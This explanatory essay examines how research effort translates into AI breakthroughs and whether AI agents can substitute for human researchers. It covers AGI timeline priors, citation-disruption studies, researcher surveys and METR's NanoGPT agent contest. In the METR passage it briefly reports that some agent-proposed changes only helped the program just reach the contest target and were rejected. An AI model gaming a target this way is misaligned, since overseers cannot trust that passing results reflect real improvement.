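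If twice as many people had worked on the problem during those ten years, with λ at 1, their failure would be stronger evidence that the problem is hard, because they would have been more likely to succeed. Their estimated hazard in the eleventh year would be about 3.3%, barely higher than the smaller team's. The estimated chance of success is therefore lower for a large workforce that has already failed than for the same workforce at the start of a search.

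Tom Davidson (2021) used this reasoning in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to estimate when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what a person should have believed in 2021 knowing only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI.

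Davidson started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events of unknown probability. It gives a chance of success of 1/(n + 2) after n failed trials. If each year counts as a trial, 64 years without AGI imply a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year, and about 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research, which Davidson considers far too high.

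He therefore replaced the 50% with a lower chance for the first trial, based on how often ambitious but feasible technologies had succeeded. With each calendar year counted as a trial, his central value was 1 in 300. In his preferred version, the chance after n failures is 1/(300 + n), so 64 years of failure reduce it from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. This gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The failures change the estimate little because someone who expected the search to take centuries should not be surprised by 64 years without success.

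Davidson also defined trials by research effort instead of years. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* explains, one version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. Each doubling of the total counts as about 70 trials, whether it takes the field from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 or from a million to two million.

This definition builds in diminishing returns. A field with constant staff adds 10% to its total research in its eleventh year, which counts as nearly ten trials, but only 2% in its fifty-first, which counts as two. In Kortum's model, the expected number of records likewise rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of total research. A growing workforce can keep the number of trials per year from falling, which is why Davidson's estimates were higher when he counted researcher-years. They were higher still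 when he counted increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. The table gives his estimated chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low chance on first trial | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

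He then combined the three versions, with a 10% initial weight on the possibility that AGI is impossible. He set the weights by intuition. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other plausible choices gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the *Grokking* post called the method "useless" because AI research has no clear first trial and no sensible way to give one a probability. Davidson accepts that research is not literally a series of independent trials, but replies that the method amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and that readers can judge whether this distribution is reasonable without believing in the trials. That answers the complaint about independence, but he acknowledges that the result still depends mostly on the first-trial probability.

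These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. In a January 2023 review of forecasts, Epoch AI put the median date from Davidson's method after 2100. The median was 2052 for the "biological anchors" model, which uses the human brain to estimate how much computing power is needed to train AI, and 2043 for the forecasting group Samotsvety. Davidson's dates were the latest partly because he ignored what AI systems could already do, intending his estimate as a starting point for people to revise with that evidence.

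### Counting the missing insights

Davidson's main model treats AGI as a single success. He also tried versions in which researchers have to achieve several goals, either in any order or one after another. These versions gave AGI a much lower probability in the first decades of research but barely changed the estimate for 2036, because he made no assumption about how many goals researchers had already achieved by 2020.

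The Median Group modeled the insights themselves. According to *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model assumes that AI progresses through an accumulation of fundamental advances in understanding, which let a system do more with the same resources. The group wanted to separate these advances from the effect of spending more on computing power. It did not expect more spending to be enough without a dramatic improvement in computing itself. In one version of Davidson's model, by contrast, an increase in computing power counts as a chance of success.

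Unlike a single event that has not happened, a count of insights could show whether the pace of discovery has kept up with the number of researchers. But someone has to decide which advances qualify and what share of the necessary ones people have already found. Suppose that researchers have made 40 such advances in 60 years, at a steady pace. That share cannot be worked out from this record alone. If the 40 advances are 80% of what AGI needs, ten are missing and would take about 15 years at the same pace. If they are only 40%, 60 are missing and would take 90 years.

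A growing workforce would narrow this gap but not close it. If the number of researchers grew by 22% a year from now on and λ were 0.5, the expected number of new advances would reach 10 after about 9 years and 60 after about 23 years.

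## Whether conceptual advances have kept pace with the number of researchers

AI papers have multiplied since the early 2010s, but nobody has a comparable count of conceptual advances, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. Some have studied how often new papers displace older ones in citations, and others have asked AI specialists how much a smaller field would have achieved. Another source of evidence is how quickly rival groups reach the same result.

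### Papers, authors and advances

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of English-language AI papers published each year rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, a 2.5-fold increase, or nearly 9% a year. Sixteen major AI conferences drew about 101,000 people in 2025, and the United States alone had about 220,000 AI authors and inventors.

The leading laboratories have grown much faster than this, and the paper counts mostly cover researchers who work elsewhere. Among the AI papers of 2024 whose authors' employers are known, 68% came from universities and 11% from companies. Yet companies built 87 of the 95 "notable" AI models of 2025, while universities working alone built one. Companies also keep many of their methods secret, so some of their discoveries may never appear in a paper.

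Epoch AI chooses notable models by hand, for record results, historical significance or many citations. Its list grew from 33 models in 2014 to 98 in 2024, roughly keeping pace with the number of papers. But the list includes each new version of a successful design, and a model can set a record without containing a new concept.

A list of conceptual advances in language models between 2013 and 2024 would be much shorter. It might include attention (2014), the transformer (2017), training on large amounts of general text before adapting a model to a task (2018), learning from human feedback (applied to language models from about 2019) and reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning (2024). That is about one every two years, with no obvious acceleration. Someone else could reasonably leave out the transformer because attention already existed, or add the scaling laws that developers use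 to decide how large a model to train. Recent advances are also harder to recognize because people have had less time to build on them.

Even a list of advances that everyone accepted would be too short to show much about whether advances have kept pace with research. Suppose the number of papers published each year grew steadily from 2013 to 2024 and the number of advances grew in proportion. About 61% of the advances would then fall in the second half of the period, compared with 50% if advances had come at a constant rate. In a list of five, that is an expected 3.1 advances instead of 2.5. A list would need well over a hundred advances to distinguish the two cases reliably.

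### How many people were close to the transformer

Eight researchers working at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. They described themselves as equal contributors and listed what each had done. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence, in which a network reads a sentence one word at a time, with self-attention, which relates all the words to one another at once. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first working models, and Noam Shazeer proposed several details of the attention mechanism.

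Much of the design came from earlier work.

| Ingredient | What it does | Authors and main institution | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | One network reads a sentence and another writes the translation | Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, Google | 2014 |
| Attention | Lets the second network look back at the most relevant words | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, University of Montreal | 2014 |
| Residual connections | Carry signals past a layer, so that very deep networks can learn | He, Zhang, Ren and Sun, Microsoft | 2015 |
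| Layer normalization | Keeps signals at a stable size during training | Ba, Kiros and Hinton, University of Toronto | 2016 |
| Attention within one text | Relates the words of a passage to one another | Cheng, Dong and Lapata, University of Edinburgh | 2016 |

Sixteen people wrote these five papers. Depending on how one assigns credit, the transformer was the work of eight people, 24 people, or a much larger field that had produced and tested its parts.

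Other groups were pursuing the same goal. DeepMind in 2016 and Facebook in May 2017 published translation systems that avoided recurrence and could process all the words of a sentence together during training. Both systems used convolutions, which combine neighboring words, and Facebook's also used attention. Several other groups had used self-attention for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. At least two teams were therefore close to Google's design, and someone else would probably have found it within a few years. A larger field helped by supplying the underlying techniques and the rival attempts. But the case shows little about what twice as many researchers would have achieved, because nobody can tell which techniques would have arrived sooner.

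### Small teams and large teams

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, used a measure that does not require anyone to choose the important ideas. It depends on whether later papers cite a paper alone or together with the older work on which it was based:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

- a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
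- b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- c is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself.

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4. A value near 1 suggests that people now treat the new paper as the starting point, and a value near −1 suggests that they see it as an addition to older work.

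Wu and his co-authors applied the measure to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. The pattern held when the same person moved between teams of different sizes, so differences between the people who join small and large teams don't fully explain it. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice their results.

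D measures citations, and a paper can change what people cite without containing a deep idea. The study also compares teams, whereas the question for AI concerns the whole field. A field that adds a thousand researchers in teams of four may get different results from one that puts them all into a few projects. Disruptive ideas also still need other people to develop them, as the transformer did.

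### Attention in large fields

A small team's idea also has to compete with everything else published that year. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, in 241 subjects, of which artificial intelligence was one of the largest. It found that the more papers a field publishes in a year, the less the ranking of its most-cited papers changes.

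In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 44% to just over 20%. Across all subjects, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. The correlation between successive years' rankings was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

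Chu and Evans propose two causes. Reviewers and readers with too much to read judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which makes unfamiliar ideas harder to publish and pushes authors toward familiar ones. New ideas also compete for attention, and Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, one can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far. In a small field, a successful paper typically took about nine years to join the most-cited 0.1%, as people gradually discovered it. In the largest fields, papers got there in less than a year or not at all.

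They also used the disruption measure. The table includes the number of highly disruptive papers, calculated from their percentages. A paper counts as highly disruptive if it is in the top 5% across all fields and years.

| Papers published in the field that year | Share with D above zero | Share that is highly disruptive | Implied number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
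| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The share of papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply as a field grows, but their number still rises. A field with 100 times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If papers are a proxy for researchers and disruptive papers for breakthroughs, the duplication exponent (λ) would be about 0.4 over the whole range, falling from about 0.6 for the first tenfold increase to only 0.2 for the second. Neither proxy is reliable, but the figures do not support the idea that large fields produce fewer breakthroughs than small ones.

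The direction of causation is also uncertain. In their supplement, Chu and Evans acknowledge that a young field may explore many directions until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts more researchers. The field's age would then explain both its growth and its settled list of famous papers. They found that field size still mattered after they controlled for time, but they cannot rule out other causes.

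The most-cited paper in molecular biology was published in 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, though Chu and Evans concede that nobody would call the field stagnant. The 1976 paper describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample, so its citations mostly reflect how many laboratories use the method, and they measure attention and habit much more directly than ideas.

### The dispute over declining disruption

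In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied a version of the disruption measure to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, counting citations in the five years after publication. In every broad field, average disruptiveness fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by more than 78% for patents between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant, which suggests that science produced about as many breakthroughs as before with far more effort.

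In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) attribute the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can cite those references, so b and c are both zero and the paper gets the highest possible score of 1 if it has at least one citation. Such records became rarer over the decades, which pulled the average down. Holst and colleagues found that most of the original documents did contain references, and that even randomly rearranged citations reproduced the decline as long as the faulty records stayed in.

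Alexander Petersen and colleagues also pointed out that reference lists have become longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite one of a paper's references by chance, which lowers D even if the ideas have not changed. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that disruptiveness still declines when they leave out papers without references. At best, the original figures greatly exaggerate the decline, because many false scores of 1 make the average start much too high.

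The dispute also affects two of Chu and Evans's findings, because they took their disruption scores from Wu's team. If missing references are more common in small or old fields, the contrast with large ones will be exaggerated. Their findings about how citations concentrate on famous papers don't use those scores, so they aren't affected.

### What AI researchers think half the effort would have cost

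The organization AI Impacts asked AI researchers to imagine that only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI over the past decade, with, for example, 500 researchers instead of 1,000 "of the same quality". It then asked how much less progress in AI capabilities they would expect. Similar questions covered other inputs. The medians for 2016 come from its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and those for 2022 from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

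| Imagined change over the past decade | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Computing hardware becomes 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 50% | 60% |
| Half the work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

Researchers therefore thought that the field depended less on how many of them there were than on cheap hardware or data. A loss of 25% to 30% corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. If AI gets harder as it advances, their answers should imply a higher λ, because a smaller field would have reached the hard problems later and so lost less progress overall.

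AI Impacts suggested that respondents think of slower algorithmic progress as "conceptual insights being half as frequent". In 2022, the median respondent expected this to reduce progress by half, twice the reduction expected from halving the number of researchers. If respondents were consistent, they believed that halving the workforce would reduce the number of insights by much less than half. However, AI Impacts gave each person only three of the five questions in 2016, and only 59 to 71 people answered each one. The hardware question also differed from a simple halving, because hardware would have been twice as expensive halfway through the decade and four times as expensive by the end.

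AI Impacts repeated the question in late 2023, in a survey of 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents again thought slower declines in computing costs would have hurt progress most. They now ranked reductions in researcher effort and algorithmic progress last. Surprisingly many people answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and her colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a further AI Impacts survey, from 2024, that again covered the pace of AI progress.

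These opinions concern AI capabilities in general, so they are not a direct estimate of how often breakthroughs occur. Surveys also differ on what is scarce. In one by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, more AI researchers named talent than computing power as a limit when they chose projects. A researcher can be short of skilled colleagues even if cheap chips have contributed more to the field's progress.

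In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 10% said it had been faster in the first. The respondents' median career was only six years long. The number of researchers was also growing, so faster progress does not mean that each researcher achieved more.

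### The case for more groups

A larger field can try ideas that a small one would ignore. Suppose only one researcher in 1,000 would take an unpopular idea seriously. A field of 500 people has a 39% chance of including at least one such person, and a field of 5,000 has a 99% chance. If the idea is right, the larger field gains far more than its average paper would suggest.

More groups also make a field less dependent on any one of them. Suppose each group independently has a 5% chance per year of finding a breakthrough. With two groups, the average wait is ten years, and without the group that succeeded, the other would have needed another 20 years on average. With ten groups, the average wait is two years, and without the successful group, the others would have needed only about 2.2 more. Adding a group to a large field therefore brings the discovery forward only slightly, but as the field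 grows, it becomes much less vulnerable to one person's illness, mistake or change of career.

Finally, a larger number of groups can check a result and build on it sooner. A 2021 blog post, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)*, calls Chu and Evans's account very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily test, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. An AI researcher who doubts a new training method can often try it within days, and even an overloaded reader is likely to notice a clear improvement in a test score. New theories lack this advantage, so they may suffer more from the crowding that Chu and Evans describe.

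### How quickly rivals copied reasoning models

Reasoning models offer a recent test of these claims. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model. OpenAI showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning on each problem, but did not publish the method.

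DeepSeek and Alibaba released previews of similar models in November, and Google followed in December. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. The Chinese company Moonshot released a comparable model the same day. Both companies explained their methods. Within days, researchers at Berkeley used less than $30 of computing power to reproduce the basic effect in a small model that learned a number puzzle.

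So rivals needed about two months to produce something similar and four to match the original. This is strong evidence that when a field has many capable groups, they copy advances quickly and the field does not depend on one company for long. How independent the copies were is disputed, since OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs.

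Discovering the approach took longer than reproducing it. Google researchers had shown by early 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, and others soon trained a model on its own successful reasoning, but o1 came more than two years later. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, its rivals knew what to pursue and could justify spending heavily on it. Their speed after September 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how soon they would have succeeded without that information.

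In early 2024, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1, so it had at least part of the solution before o1 appeared. If several groups were already close, OpenAI's absence might have delayed reasoning models by only a year or so. That would support the claim that a large field is robust. It would also mean that each of those groups, including OpenAI, affected the date of the discovery less than its success suggests.

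### Few breakthroughs or few people looking for them

If breakthroughs respond weakly to headcount, the reason may be that extra people get in one another's way even when they search for new ideas. Alternatively, most of them may choose safe projects, so that the number who are searching hardly grows. The hazard rate from the previous section can include both:

hazard = a × (f × N)^λ

Here f is the fraction of the N researchers who look for conceptual advances. If a field grows from 100 people to 1,000 while f falls from 20% to 4%, the number of people searching rises only from 20 to 40, so the hazard doubles if λ is 1. Estimating λ from total headcount instead would give about 0.3. A field where f stayed the same and λ really was 0.3 would show the same growth in headcount and the same rise in the hazard.

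If a funder raised f from 4% to 8% by persuading people to change projects, the hazard would double in the field where λ is 1 but rise by only 23% in the field where λ is 0.3.

Some of the citation evidence suggests that researchers' choices matter. Chu and Evans found that even established scientists cite famous papers more as their field grows, so the habit isn't limited to weaker newcomers. Wu and his co-authors found that the same people do less disruptive work in larger teams. Both results suggest that people respond to their surroundings, which a funder or a laboratory could change. But neither group observed which projects people considered and rejected, and the sandpile mechanism Chu and Evans describe would hold back new ideas even if every researcher were adventurous.

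The estimates of about 0.4 from their disruption figures and 0.4 to 0.5 from the surveys can't be used to separate the two explanations either. They are only roughly similar, which may be a coincidence, since one comes from citations and the other from opinions about AI capabilities. Rising difficulty (β) could also keep the number of breakthroughs flat while more people search for them. Based on this evidence, doubling the number of AI researchers probably would not double the number of breakthroughs, but it is unclear how much of the shortfall a field could recover by letting more of its people take risks.

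## Whether AI systems count as extra researchers

A laboratory can start a thousand copies of an AI system within minutes, while recruiting and training a thousand researchers takes years. Standard models of automated research add those copies to the headcount. Because research effort (S) is a single number in the Jones equation, an AI system half as productive as a person counts as half a researcher, and two copies can replace that person in any kind of work. If this is right, AI could enlarge the research workforce far faster than hiring can. But if no number of copies can replace the people with the best ideas, the headcount could grow enormously without making conceptual advances any more common.

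Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, objects to this way of counting in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

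The objection does not necessarily make rapid acceleration less likely. Chan and colleagues also suspect that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, but they list this as a reason the return to research effort (r) could be higher than existing estimates. If a better AI system can do work that no number of weaker ones could, counting copies understates how much improving AI systems adds to the research workforce.

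### How many researchers a company could run

Chan and his co-authors estimate how large an AI workforce could be by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that equals one researcher's working day, then:

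10 trillion / 500,000 = 20 million researchers

The central estimate is 20 million, and allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

The calculation assumes AI systems as good as top human researchers that cost no more to run than today's systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including what it needs to serve customers. OpenAI can already generate this much text, but its research is not advancing as if it had 20 million expert employees. Tokens measure how much work AI systems attempt, but converting them into a number of researchers requires knowing which work the systems can do.

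### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and tracks two quantities. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research output a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Raising efficiency is like adding AI researchers, because the same chips produce more research.

The tasks cannot easily replace one another, so the ones that only people can do limit the total. However much AI labor is available, the limit is:

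greatest research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, this limit equals the one in Benjamin Jones's model if people did all the work to begin with. Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61, and the table shows the research capacity his equations imply, as a multiple of what the human staff could achieve alone.

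| AI labor relative to human staff | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | about 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a laboratory gains little by increasing its AI labor from 10 to 1,000 times its human staff. If its AI labor is only 10 times its human staff, it gains nothing when the share of tasks AI can do rises from 90% to 99%, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

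Progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both must be above 1.

The efficiency return is the same kind of ratio as r, but it mainly concerns the cost of running models instead of training them. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, the most relevant of which comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. The result is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is only slightly above 1:

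efficiency return = ln 2.5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

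| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values of the uncertain inputs. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of them, but he warns that this share is not the probability of continued acceleration. The speed of efficiency growth matters most. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

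Tadepalli's model only partly addresses the objection about Radford. He acknowledges that it still lets quantity replace quality within a single task, so a system that does the task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. The model therefore leaves out any acceleration that comes from AI systems having better research judgment than people.

Measuring difficulty by time is also a problem because an expert may take only ten minutes to decide which of five projects deserves a year of work. The model would treat that decision as an easy task that AI systems can already do. If such decisions are what separates Radford from the students, the capability return of 3.45 is too optimistic. Tadepalli also leaves out experiment compute, which could hold back progress even if both returns were above 1.

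### Agents that pick the easy gains

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples more cheaply than a person but can't reach the top of the tree. The robot may find low apples that people have missed, but it can never pick every apple on the tree. A low apple is any improvement the agent can find, whether or not a person would consider it easy.

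Suppose AI agents can find 30% of the remaining improvements to an algorithm. For each $1,000 spent on agents, they find half of the improvements they can still find. For each $1,000 spent on people, they find 5% of all the improvements that are left.

| Money spent | Improvements found by agents alone | Improvements found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 15% | 5% |
| $2,000 | 22.5% | 9.8% |
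| $4,000 | 28.1% | 18.5% |
| $7,000 | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| $20,000 | 30% | 64% |

Agents find more of the improvements than people do for the same spending, up to about $7,000. A laboratory with both would spend its first $2,000 on agents and then switch to people, because the next $1,000 would yield 3.75% of the improvements if spent on agents and 3.9% if spent on people.

The example also shows why running an agent twice does not double its contribution. The agent finds 22.5% of the improvements with the first $2,000 but only another 5.6% with the second, because it searches among the same easy improvements again. A million more copies would find those sooner but would not find the harder ones.

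In this model, progress jumps with each new generation of AI systems, then stalls until a better one arrives. People then keep improving the algorithm at the same proportional rate as before. In practice, progress could still look smooth because companies release new models often and people's discoveries create new work for agents. Progress could also accelerate without human help if each generation improved the next by more than the last one had, which would require a large supply of undiscovered but fairly simple improvements.

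Cunningham and Shetty find this pattern in several fields. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training program of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and he hadn't found them himself, but they were not groundbreaking research. The mathematician Terence Tao gave a similar account of Paul Erdős's open problems. People had solved about 50 with AI assistance, but about 600 remained.

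Cunningham and Shetty are less certain how much human work an agent's gains are worth, giving one figure of about a week and another of about a month. The model also becomes hard to test if people call an improvement "low" only after an agent has found it. A useful test would have to predict where agents will stall.

### How far agents get in the NanoGPT contest

In July 2026, METR published a comparison of agents and people using the NanoGPT training contest. It introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value than people only below that budget.

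METR first estimated what human progress costs. Two leading contestants described six of their improvements, which had taken 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used an AI system to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six known improvements. The result was about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

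This figure probably leaves out a lot of work. One contestant spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about the contest, and he did not assign those hours to any particular record. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours the two contestants reported for each of the six improvements. The figure also excludes the time other researchers spent on ideas that contestants borrowed. By the AI system's estimates, a newly invented improvement took about eight times as much work per 1% gain as a borrowed one.

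METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of their experiments, and let them work for up to five days. The models started from the contest's 78th record, set in March 2026, and could use up to 32 Nvidia H100 chips at a time. The apparent gains from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Of the two newest, Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. These gains are small compared with the roughly $250,000 worth of labor that METR estimates people had put into the contest.

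The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two newest models' ideas good enough to accept, but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of which made small changes to the same few settings. Its best idea was a faster way to load training data, which it found by studying how long each step took. Some rejected changes only helped the program just reach the contest's target and would have been useless elsewhere.

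The results fit the apple-picking model, but Shetty and Cunningham also worked on the METR study, so the model and the study are not independent. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that the agents would have made much more progress with cheaper experiments. The agents started from a program that already contained some improvements by AI systems, so they had fewer easy gains left to find.

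The study doesn't cover Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. If each new model brings another jump in performance, results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may be a poor guide to what the best systems could do by October 2026. METR also tested agents only on their own, and a person and an agent working together might do better than either would alone.

### How much a better model has to add

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, which avoids the need to count AI researchers. They measure the improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

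Progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if:

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They take r to be 1. For the last term they use 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each point then has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which eventually doubles efficiency again.

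To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points less. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. Anthropic employees later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gives:

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

This is below the threshold of 15% per point, which would have required AI to make research between 11 and 12 times as productive over the same period. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be about 2% to 4% per point by the same calculation.

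The conclusion is sensitive to r. If r were 2, which some combinations of published estimates allow, the threshold would fall to about 8%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The average could also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and his co-authors think the gain per point is probably rising.

They also estimate roughly how many extra copies of an AI researcher would match an improvement in its ability. Older research on how far extra computing power for running a model can replace extra training implies that one more ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. If running AI researchers took up a third of a laboratory's research spending, each point would raise its total research effort by only about 5% to 10%. Even at the top of the range, running them would have to take up more than half of research spending for each point to add 15%.

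These figures come from earlier models and different tasks. They also depend on the assumption, which Tadepalli rejects, that a fixed increase in copies can always make up for a lost point. If a new model has an idea that no number of older copies would have had, the exchange rate does not apply to that idea.

### AI-generated research ideas

Contests and indexes mostly measure how well AI systems solve problems that people have already defined, but a conceptual advance requires thinking of a new approach and recognizing that it is worth pursuing.

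Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) tested the first step, generating ideas, in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas but slightly less feasible.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. When other experts reviewed these papers, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, erasing the AI system's earlier advantage. On many measures, the human ideas now scored higher. An idea can seem original because nobody has tried it, and the reason nobody has tried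 it may be that it does not work. The AI systems in these studies are much older than those of late 2026, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison shows why ratings of untested ideas are weak evidence.

AI systems can also struggle when they do a whole project themselves. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four such attempts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both research taste and execution. Four attempts are too few to show how often such projects fail.

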